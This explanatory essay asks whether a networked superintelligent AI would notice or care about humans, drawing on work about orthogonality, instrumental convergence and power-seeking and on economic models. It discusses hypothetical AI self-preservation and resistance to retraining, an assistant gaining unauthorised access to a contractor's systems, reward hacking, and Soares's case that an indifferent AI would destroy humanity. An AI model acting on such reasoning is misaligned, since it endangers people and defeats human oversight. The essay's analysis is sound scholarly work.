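# Would a networked AI notice or care about humans, and what would motivate it?

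## Awareness, use and concern: what the question asks

Networked AI is artificial intelligence whose abilities come from many connected parts, which may be copies of one model, a team of agents, or a market of agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, today usually a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. Researchers in AI safety, law and philosophy disagree about how such a network would treat people if it became a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Some expect it to understand people but be indifferent to them. Others expect it to bargain with people, care about them slightly, or never form any idea of them beyond their purchases. They disagree partly because some of the facts are not yet known, and partly because "notice" and "care" can each mean several things.

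Suppose a chain with several thousand shops hands its pricing and ordering to one AI system whose target is profit. Every night the system reads the day's sales records, forecasts what each shop will sell, sets the next day's prices and sends orders to the warehouses. This example raises three separate questions: does the system know that there are customers, does it have a use for them, and does it give their welfare any weight?

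The parts of such a system already exist. Dollar General, an American discount chain with 21,000 shops, is using AI to unify forecasting, replenishment and allocation (Stroh, 2026, *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*). *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account from inside the company, describes a system that estimates each product's price elasticity, meaning how sensitive its sales are to its price, and then searches for prices that meet the company's revenue and margin targets. If a product has an elasticity of 0.3, a 10 per cent price rise reduces unit sales by about 3 per cent, so revenue rises by about 7 per cent. The elasticity might be low because people love the product or because they need it and have no alternative, and the number is the same either way. Planners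 also give the system some rules based on psychology, such as keeping a single-serve item under $1.99, but not the reasons for them.

Ordering looks much the same. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, report on a neural network that by October 2025 was ordering stock for every product Alibaba sells on its Tmall shopping site, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. On day *t*, *d* customers each try to buy one unit of a product, and the warehouse holds *I* units. Two numbers score the network's orders:

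- stockout rate = the share of days on which *d* ≥ *I*
- turnover time = average leftover stock ÷ average daily sales

Training reduces a weighted mix of stockout rate and turnover time. In Alibaba's offline tests, cutting the stockout rate by one per cent counted about as much as cutting turnover time by two days. A customer is represented as one unit of demand, *d*. On days when the stock ran out, Alibaba extrapolates *d* from the time at which the product sold out, rather than counting it.

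### Three answers that come apart

A system is aware of humans if it has an internal model that represents them as people with beliefs and wants. The ordering network probably has no such model, since nothing in its inputs or its target requires more than a good forecast of *d*. A network that large could still, in principle, learn something about shoppers that its makers never asked for.

A system has an instrumental interest in people when what they do, own or permit helps or hinders its goal. The shop system has a strong interest of this kind because it can't make a profit without customers.

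Concern for humans means giving people's welfare or wishes some weight for their own sake, and indifference means giving them no such weight, for or against. If two price lists brought in exactly the same profit, now and later, but one left customers better off, a system with even slight concern would pick that one. A hostile system would pick the other, and an indifferent system would have no reason to prefer either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question because a badly specified objective can do great damage without malice.

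| System | Aware of people? | Has a use for them? | Concerned for them? | Effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales agent that works out a shopper's fears and plays on them | Yes | Yes | No | Harmful |
| A stock-ordering network with a stockout target | No | Yes | No | Mostly helpful |
| A pricing system that raises the price of water after a flood because sales hold up | No | Yes | No | Harmful |
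| Automated traders that outbid a town for electricity to run other machines | No | No | No | Harmful |

The sales agent is the case that worries people most. It is often summed up as "the genie knows but doesn't care", a phrase that *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* cites and then qualifies. Current models learn what concepts like helpfulness and honesty mean very early in training, from a vast amount of human text. They could understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but learning them so early makes it more likely that the concepts also shape their motives.

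When Alibaba piloted its network on a tenth of its imported products in July 2024, the average stockout rate on those products fell by 0.83 per cent relative to the rest, and turnover time fell by 9.5 days. More shoppers found what they came for, and the network didn't need a concept of a shopper to achieve this. Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement, though, and in the main rollout of April 2025 turnover got faster but stockouts did not measurably change. The benefit to shoppers came from the network's target, which happened to match something they wanted, and the same network would have acted differently with a target that matched less well.

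The table has no row for a system that is concerned for people but unaware of them, and an example is hard to construct. If a manager forbade price rises on infant formula, the system would obey, but the concern would be the manager's. A system can be useful or harmful to people without being aware of them, but concern seems to require at least a little awareness, because the system can't weigh people's welfare itself unless something in it represents that welfare.

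None of this requires consciousness. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) define awareness as a system's ability to take in information, keep it, and use it when acting towards a goal. They leave open whether such a system has subjective experience. They point to aviation, where "situation awareness" has long meant perceiving the relevant features of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating changes. A crew can have it jointly, and nobody infers that the crew has a group mind. *AI Awareness* (2025) similarly treats awareness as a measurable capacity to represent and reason about one's own states and surroundings. Awareness of humans is narrower than either definition. By the standard of Meertens and colleagues, the ordering network is aware of demand but has no model of a person who wants a kettle.

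In a network, the answer also depends on which part is examined. Meertens and colleagues note that testing single drones reveals little about what a swarm can do. The reverse problem arises in the shops. The chain might add a chatbot that understands very well what customers think and feel, while the component that sets the prices receives only an order total from it.

### What counts as a networked AI

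Suppose the chain runs one model in thousands of copies, one for each shop. The copies share their parameters and perhaps their objectives and preferences, so what the model counts as itself may exist many times over. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test of what a model counts as itself, in which researchers tell it that an identical deployment is running elsewhere and ask whether that deployment is itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested that where software minds can copy themselves and swap memories, it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. Asking what would motivate such a network is close to asking what would motivate the one model.

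In a directed team, by contrast, the parts differ and one of them assigns the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report: one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator assigns the tasks and writes the summary. The engineering literature sometimes uses "networked AI" only for something close to this. *Networked AI* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system of varied agents that keep learning from one another while a regulating layer keeps the system stable. Its equations have symbols for the agents, the messages between them, the environment and the control signal, but none specifically for people, who would have to be included as part of the environment or as whoever issues the control signal.

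In a market of separately owned agents, each agent serves its owner, and prices coordinate the work instead of a central planner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts such markets by whether someone designed them or they arose unplanned, and by how freely they exchange with the human economy. An unplanned, fully open market amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy. General intelligence might first appear in a network like this, spread across specialists that each lack it alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this possibility patchwork AGI.

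The broadest candidate for a networked AI is the whole internet together with its users, which some writers have likened to a global brain. People are parts of this system, so asking whether it notices them is a bit like asking whether a company notices its staff. The system might notice people only through the tasks they do or leave undone.

Real networks will mix these kinds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap agents that disappear when the job is done. In the process, the network gains unauthorised access to a defence contractor's systems. The legal question is which AI did it, and the same question arises for anyone who asks what "the AI" wanted.

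### Where a goal comes from

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom mentions filing a tax return, which nearly everyone does to avoid trouble and hardly anyone does from an urge to do it. A system is concerned for people if their welfare or wishes are part of its final goals, and its interest in them is instrumental if they figure only in its plans. The two can look the same for years, until circumstances change and the system drops an instrumental goal that no longer helps. Bostrom also notes that an agent might deliberately turn keeping its promises into a final goal, so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

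Instructions are the most obvious source of a goal. The chain's managers tell the system to raise margins by two points and never to run out of milk. But the system already has tendencies when it receives those instructions. Arbel and colleagues list pretraining, reinforcement learning, instruction-tuning, prompts and accumulated memories among the things that shape an AI's objectives, and note that no human fully controls or observes the mixture.

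Reinforcement learning rewards certain behaviour, and whatever inside the model produced that behaviour gains influence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the example of a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing a scoring model. An agent that wants reward itself gets the highest score. So does an agent with an unrelated long-term aim that sees a good score as the way to stay in use, and so may an agent with no overall aim, only narrow habits that fit the tests. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent that sincerely wants what its developers intended can score worse than all of these. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concludes that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. An AI that users rate highly may therefore care about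 those users or only about the ratings.

Competition can then select among whole agents or firms, regardless of what people told or trained them to want. If a thousand chains run such systems and the least profitable keep closing, the survivors will behave as though profit were their goal, even if a few of their founders had gentler aims. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) provides some experimental support. In its experiments, populations of language-model agents copied whichever strategies performed best. Strategies written with a collective attitude ended up with 18 to 56 per cent of the population in groups of four, but only 9 to 19 per cent in groups of 64.

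But selection does not have to work against people. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AIs and owned by humans. They argue that these companies would generally obey the law even if none of the AIs in charge cared about lawfulness, because damages would reduce the resources they need. This is instrumental interest without concern, and it depends on someone enforcing the law.

Writers on the subject hold four main views of what a very intelligent networked AI would make of people:

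- It would understand people well and give their welfare no weight, because great intelligence can serve almost any final goal.
- It would register people only as demand, labour and prices, as in the "ascended economy" that Scott Alexander imagined in *Ascended Economy?*, where economic activity drifts away from human control until no relation remains.
- It would care about people at least a little, because models that learn from human writing and human approval pick up some human concerns along the way.
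- It would deal with people because it pays to, since they own property, enforce laws and can help or get in the way.

These views differ on whether a network can have motives of its own, beyond those of its parts and their owners. They also differ on whether it needs to represent people at all to do its work well, and whether any concern a system has for people lasts when it pursues an economic goal.

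## The view that it would understand people and not care about them

The best-known case for expecting a superintelligence to understand people and be indifferent to them comes from Bostrom and from the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Whatever the goal was, the system would probably seek more resources and try to keep running and keep its goal. People use many of the same resources and can get in the way, so the system would harm them even though it had nothing against them. The argument is about an agent with goals of its own, so it fits a network of copies that share a goal better than a market of agents with different owners.

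### Intelligence and final goals

The first step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The few exceptions include a very simple system, which couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a clever system that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

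Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would find out what is morally right and act on it. His first reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely good at planning and never form those beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps this man is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

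The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is also possible, so concluding that one would probably be indifferent requires a further claim about how people build these systems. Bostrom makes one such claim, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was a natural assumption in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write the goal in code. It is less obvious for language models, which start from a vast amount of human writing and whose goals nobody writes in code. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect indifference, because they think only a tiny fraction of possible goals would leave people flourishing. Those who expect some slight kindness disagree with them on this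 point.

### Knowing what people want

The usual model of a goal-directed agent makes sense of the slogan that the AI "knows but doesn't care". The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest

expected value = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if it takes that action, and U is how highly its final goals rank the outcome. Everything the agent knows about people goes into P. Suppose a network could predict, for any two futures, which one each person alive would prefer and how strongly. It would be very good at pleasing people, and just as good at deceiving them or keeping them quiet. Which of these it did would depend on U, and U might not mention people at all.

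In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

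An AI's answer that it would do no such thing is good evidence against the idea that it would misunderstand the request. It is much weaker evidence that the AI would care, because an indifferent system with a good model of people could give the same answer. The slogan, though, establishes only that knowing what humans want doesn't guarantee caring about it. It leaves open whether the two tend to occur together in systems that learn human concepts early in training, before they have settled motives.

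Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an indifferent AI would keep people around out of curiosity or an interest in history. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they point out that chess programs win without feeling dedicated, and they expect that a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without being curious. Even if it did like interesting things, they think it could almost always use the same matter and energy to make something more interesting than humans. An AI that valued its own history might be content with a record of how our atoms were arranged. All of this assumes an AI that can build more interesting minds, or make complete records, fairly easily. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but a weaker system that wanted to study people would have to leave them alive.

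### What most goals call for

The second step is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would have many of the same instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued for it in 2008 using microeconomic theory. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the four drives that he expected in any efficient goal-directed system: to become more efficient, to protect its goal from changes, to acquire resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown. Omohundro thought these drives would arise without being programmed in, and called them tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom is a little more cautious. He claims that such instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

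A system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, which need metal, land and electricity. It will calculate no more digits if someone switches it off, and far fewer if someone changes its goal to playing chess, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent both. People could also be a threat simply because they might want the electricity it uses. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same example and concludes that even this system would have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats.

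The argument changes somewhat when the agent is a network. Bostrom observes that software that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular copy or machine, and may then care more about keeping its goal than about surviving. If a retail chain runs one model in thousands of shops, switching off the copy in one shop does little to hinder the model's goal, while retraining all the copies could end that goal. So a network like this might tolerate losing parts of itself and still resist correction. Someone who tested it by shutting down a single copy would learn little about whether it would resist being corrected.

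Bostrom also allows that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals. It might have a final goal about what kind of agent to become, such as a compassionate one. Or part of its goals might take a lot of storage and processing but hardly ever affect a decision, in which case it might discard that part. A network that spent nearly all its time dealing with other machines might rarely use its concern for humans, and so might have reason to discard it.

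### From useful to pursued

Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

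The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the usual arguments mainly support the first. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival. An agent usually has a set of final goals, and staying switched on might help with one but hinder the set as a whole. A system that wanted to compute digits of pi and also wanted to obey its operators could have good reason to let them turn it off.

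How much damage does this do to the view that a networked AI would be indifferent? Suppose a network could gain *G*, measured in whatever it values, by diverting a city's electricity, and that this would do harm *H* to the residents. If the network gives weight *w* to that harm, and nothing else is at stake, it will divert the electricity when

*G* > *w* × *H*

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his own *w* is well above zero. For an indifferent system, *w* is zero by definition, so any gain is reason enough to harm the residents unless they can give it some other reason not to. His objection therefore leaves the step from indifference to harm largely intact, but it does undermine the claim that we can expect catastrophe from intelligent agents in general, whatever they care about.

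Thorstad then asks whether misalignment would produce the indifference that the argument needs. By most definitions, a system is misaligned if its goals are even slightly off, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe would require much worse misalignment. The system might give far too little weight to human disempowerment (a very low *w*), or it might value something else so much that the gains within its reach outweighed an ordinary concern for people (a very high *G*). The second possibility seems to me the bigger problem for an optimist, because the gains within reach grow with the system's abilities. Concern that is strong enough to protect a city from a modest network may be too weak once the network could use a continent's electricity.

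The known examples of misaligned goals mostly come from small systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that a system trained on text about nearly all areas of knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes, and that none of them is nearly as severe as the misalignment a catastrophe would require. He is right about the examples, but a better understanding of what the trainers meant would not necessarily have prevented either mistake. The first agent's reward went up whether it watered the dry plants or merely stopped seeing them. Researchers rewarded the second agent for opening chests, but in training it also picked up the goal of collecting keys,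 and an agent can have a stray goal like that even if it understands its task perfectly well.

The philosopher Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers two kinds of account, one based on raising the goal's probability and one based on how well an action fits with the goal, and doubts that either can support Bostrom's conclusions about danger.

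### Counting goals

Because the informal argument has left many philosophers unconvinced, several researchers have tried to prove a version of it. Alexander Turner and colleagues produced the best-known theorem in 2021. In Thorstad's presentation, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

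Here V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, and that moving towards more options tends to be best.

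For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle in any one of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these four states at random, each is equally likely to get the highest. A patient agent goes for the highest reward, so it stays on in three cases out of four. With 99 other states, it would stay on in 99 cases out of 100, simply because shutdown is only one of the 100 states it could end in.

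In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and three others remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 15, so most agents go there and stay. Either this would work, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but anyone who gives it has admitted that we can learn little about what the agent will want by counting states.

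Thorstad also doubts that it matters how an agent would behave with its rewards shuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we shuffled his values among these options and the many other crimes he could commit against her, most of the results would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for an AI that can learn about morality. This seems right as a reply to the theorem, but the theorem can't settle, for either side, whether training is as reliable as a decent upbringing. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking control of humanity, and Turner and colleagues connected the two with a conjecture about agents accumulating resources.

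Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea with fewer assumptions. He imagines an agent that maximises expected value, and assumes nothing about its final goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others. An option gives the agent more power if it lets it bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. When one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. When the option widens the range in every direction, as a large supply of money, energy or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

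Real choices are seldom so clear, because each option usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to take. His proof uses a choice between two options. If there are ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/4, while the other nine have 1/12 each.

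| What the agent is like | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of getting the one thing it likes. No single ranking of the options by power predicts both choices.

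An important exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. It appeals to almost every agent in Tarsney's model, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or stands to lose a great deal by trying. His conclusion therefore depends a lot on the agent's circumstances. Where many powerful agents hold one another in check, seeking power is risky, and we may be able to predict little about what any of them will do from the fact that power is useful. A market of separately owned agents looks like this case. A network of copies that share one goal and run much of the economy might have a real chance of near-absolute power, and for that kind of network the old argument keeps most of its force, provided that the network is an agent in Tarsney's sense at all.

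Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* takes a similar approach but reaches a more sceptical result. He finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards some choices, including ones that preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he doesn't find a general tendency to seek power. One reader of the draft objected that the models left out the relevant actions, such as acquiring resources to use later. Gallow answered that he had tried to prove things about every decision the agent could face. Both may have a point, since a result that holds for every possible decision can easily miss a strong tendency in the decisions that actually come up.

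Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that real AIs will have random goals. Tarsney says they might have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or values close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. He adds that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. For example, if a group of friends all want mushrooms on their pizza, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, each of them has complete power over the order. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power starts to limit another's.

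### Whether a rational agent would keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a different objection to Bostrom's argument for goal-keeping in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They point out that the argument appeals only to means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose an agent gives up its goal on Monday and so fails to achieve it on Tuesday. By Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal of its own. On their view, the agent was not irrational at any point.

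In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants the wall blue and is rejecting something she needs to get it. Southan and his co-authors hold that this kind of means is special, since Marian can only fail after she has lost the goal. The critic answers that she is irrational because she doesn't take the means, regardless of when the failure comes.

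The disagreement is partly about what having a goal involves. An agent will protect its current goal if it judges the whole future by that goal, but it has no reason to if it judges each future day by whatever goal it will have on that day. The second kind of agent might be hard to put to use, because if it could rewrite itself, it would want to switch to goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepted in the discussion that developers might plausibly build AIs of the first kind. He objects that the argument would then rely on facts about how people make AIs, when instrumental convergence was supposed to hold for any rational agent.

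The timing problem is of little practical help to people living alongside such a system. If an AI doesn't guard its goal, its makers might be able to correct it. Southan and colleagues say only that it wouldn't be irrational for the AI to let them, and don't predict that it will. An AI with a harmful goal could still do a great deal of damage before anyone corrected it.

### What follows from complete indifference

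The last step in the argument is from an AI that wants resources to one that harms people. Soares argues that if a very capable AI were completely indifferent to humanity and to sentient life generally, it would have reasons to destroy us. He explicitly treats whether an AI would be that indifferent as a separate argument. He believes it would be, and thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

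His first reason is the energy in living things. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This one-off gain is small, but an indifferent AI can take it as well as the sunlight, and will do so as long as the energy is worth more to it than the effort of collecting it. Soares also thinks a faster start might be valuable to an AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe put them out of reach.

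The sun is the more serious case. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors, or took it apart, would freeze the Earth even if it needed nothing here. Only about one part in two billion of the sun's output reaches the Earth, so an AI that left a gap for us would lose very little energy. An AI with even a little concern for people might do that, but one with none would have no reason to. This assumes engineering far beyond what people can do, and some of Soares's readers doubted that there is enough accessible material to build the collectors.

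Soares's third reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a dangerous rival to the first. He thinks killing us would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owned from such a rival. This gives the AI a reason to stop us from building one, but it isn't obvious that killing everyone is the easiest way to do so. Controlling the supply of advanced chips might be enough, and it would leave people alive but with very little say over their future.

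Soares also responds to the objection that humans haven't wiped out cows. He replies that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to us than the cow, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses exist because some people like horses. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI would likewise replace us with better trading partners instead of trading with us.

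Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a prediction of extinction always needs its own argument, beyond one for terrible harm. People live in many different places and conditions, and some might survive even an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Soares's example of the sun explains this, because nowhere on Earth would be safe. His argument is weaker for the period before an AI could do anything like that, when it would still depend on power stations and factories that people run.

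An indifferent AI might also do better by leaving things as they are. *Artificial Intelligence, Rationality, and the World Wide Web* (2018) raises the possibility that a superintelligence would choose to leave the existing order alone. One reason, which Thorstad attributes to Gallow, is that disempowering humanity could reduce an AI's options by leaving fewer agents for it to interact with. A networked AI that ran on human-built infrastructure and earned its resources from human customers would have more to lose than most. But it would leave us alone only while it had more to lose than to gain by disturbing us, and if it kept improving its own factories and power supply, it would have less and less to lose.

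## The view that it would register people only as economic quantities

Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that finds people in the way of its goal. Another argument is that an economy could harm people without such an agent. People matter to an economy as workers, customers and owners, and a highly automated economy might need them less and less in each role. Thousands of automated firms could then use up the resources people need to live, even though none had a goal concerning people. This worry applies more to a market of separately owned agents than to a network of copies with one shared goal.

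Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, described an economy like this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which was inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the money, or the car, for some further reason.

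The company then replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection. It replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that is very good at running businesses. Each change increases profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. Once every company has done the same, automated banks lend to automated firms, which sell to other automated firms. Alexander calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". It could dig mines, lay railways and perhaps spread into space.

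The first few replacements are much easier to explain than the last ones. A company can decide to replace its staff, as many have, but no company decides to replace the mother who buys the car. She stops buying if she runs out of money or if other buyers outbid her for the batteries. So the scenario depends on whether an economy could continue without customers like her, and whether anything would lead it to do so.

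### Steel, robots and no human buyer

Alexander's smallest example has two firms, one that makes mining robots out of steel and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep trading with each other and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines 12 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots mine 1,200 tonnes, enough for 120 new ones. Those mine 1,440 tonnes, enough for 144. After *n* generations there are 100 × 1.2ⁿ robots, or about 3,800 after twenty, without any human buying anything. If each robot mines only 9 tonnes, the hundred are replaced by 90, then 81, and the loop dies out unless somebody outside it keeps supplying steel.

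The 12-tonne loop could also serve people. A hundred robots need 1,000 tonnes of steel to replace themselves, which leaves 200 tonnes in every generation for cars and bridges. If the spare steel went into more robots instead, the loop would grow through the same physical process.

Economists have a general test for whether a set of industries can keep itself going. Parys (2021), in *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions*, traces it to a short paper from 1949 by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and David Hawkins, a philosopher who had worked on the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. The test starts from the equation

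*x* = *Ax* + *c*

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces, *A* is a table showing how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every good, and *c* is what remains for other uses. With a single good, *A* is one number, and the economy can produce a surplus only if that number is below 1. In the robot example it is 10/12, because mining a tonne of steel wears out robots containing 10/12 of a tonne. With many goods, all the eigenvalues of *A* must be below 1 in absolute value. Eigenvalues measure how much a table stretches or shrinks a list of quantities when applied to it repeatedly.

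It has to act repeatedly because every input has inputs of its own. To deliver one spare tonne of steel, the loop must also mine the 10/12 of a tonne that goes into robots, then the steel for the robots that mine *that* steel, and so on. The total is

1 + 10/12 + (10/12)² + … = 6 tonnes

If each robot mines only 9 tonnes, the fraction is 10/9, the sum grows without limit, and no amount of mining produces a surplus. If we treat steel and robots as separate industries, the largest eigenvalue is √(10/12), or about 0.91, in the first case and about 1.05 in the second. Textbooks usually call *c* "final demand" and describe it as household purchases, but the condition also applies if the owners turn all of *c* into more robots.

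Alexander said he didn't know nearly enough to judge whether a whole economy could form such a loop. Damon Binder, who studies risks from advanced AI at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since tried to work it out. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he took the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and assumed that robots and computers did all the work, with no other new technology. He found that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested everything. The cost of the robots makes surprisingly little difference to the result because they are cheap compared with the workers they replace. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out the method, the economy would still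 double in just over two years if the robots and computing power cost ten times as much.

Binder's estimate depends on AI that can do all the mental work people do and also operate machinery. With such AI, his tables suggest that the industrial economy would easily pass the Hawkins-Simon test. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and running everything on solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. One reader thought that chip factories might delay growth because they are very complex and slow to build. These problems could make growth much slower than the headline figure, but none of them would stop it permanently.

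### The values that a market implies

An economy that can produce things without people can still produce them for people. In a market, the share that people get depends mostly on what they can pay, and there is a precise way to say what follows from this. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a perfectly competitive market ends up at the point that maximises a weighted sum

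W = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where each U is one consumer's utility, a measure of how well off that consumer is, and each α is the weight which that consumer's utility gets. A consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, meaning the benefit they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the poor person's utility gets the smaller weight.

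In *The Market's Social Welfare Function* (2003), the economist Brad DeLong explains why by considering what happens if a little bread is moved from Ann to Bob. If the market outcome maximises the weighted sum of people's well-being, such a small transfer can't change the sum, because otherwise a transfer in one direction or the other would raise it. So Ann's weight times the value of the bread to her must equal Bob's weight times its value to him. Both face the same price for bread, and both have bought it up to the point where another dollar's worth does them as much good as a dollar spent on anything else. If an extra dollar would do Bob ten times as much good as it would do Ann, he must have a tenth of her weight.

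Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to anyone. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1 ÷ wealth, and the weights are proportional to wealth itself. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) uses the same assumption to explain what the weights mean in practice. Take three households with wealth of 90, 10 and 0, and then let machines with wealth of 900 into the same market:

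| Buyer | Wealth | Weight with only households | Weight with machine buyers |
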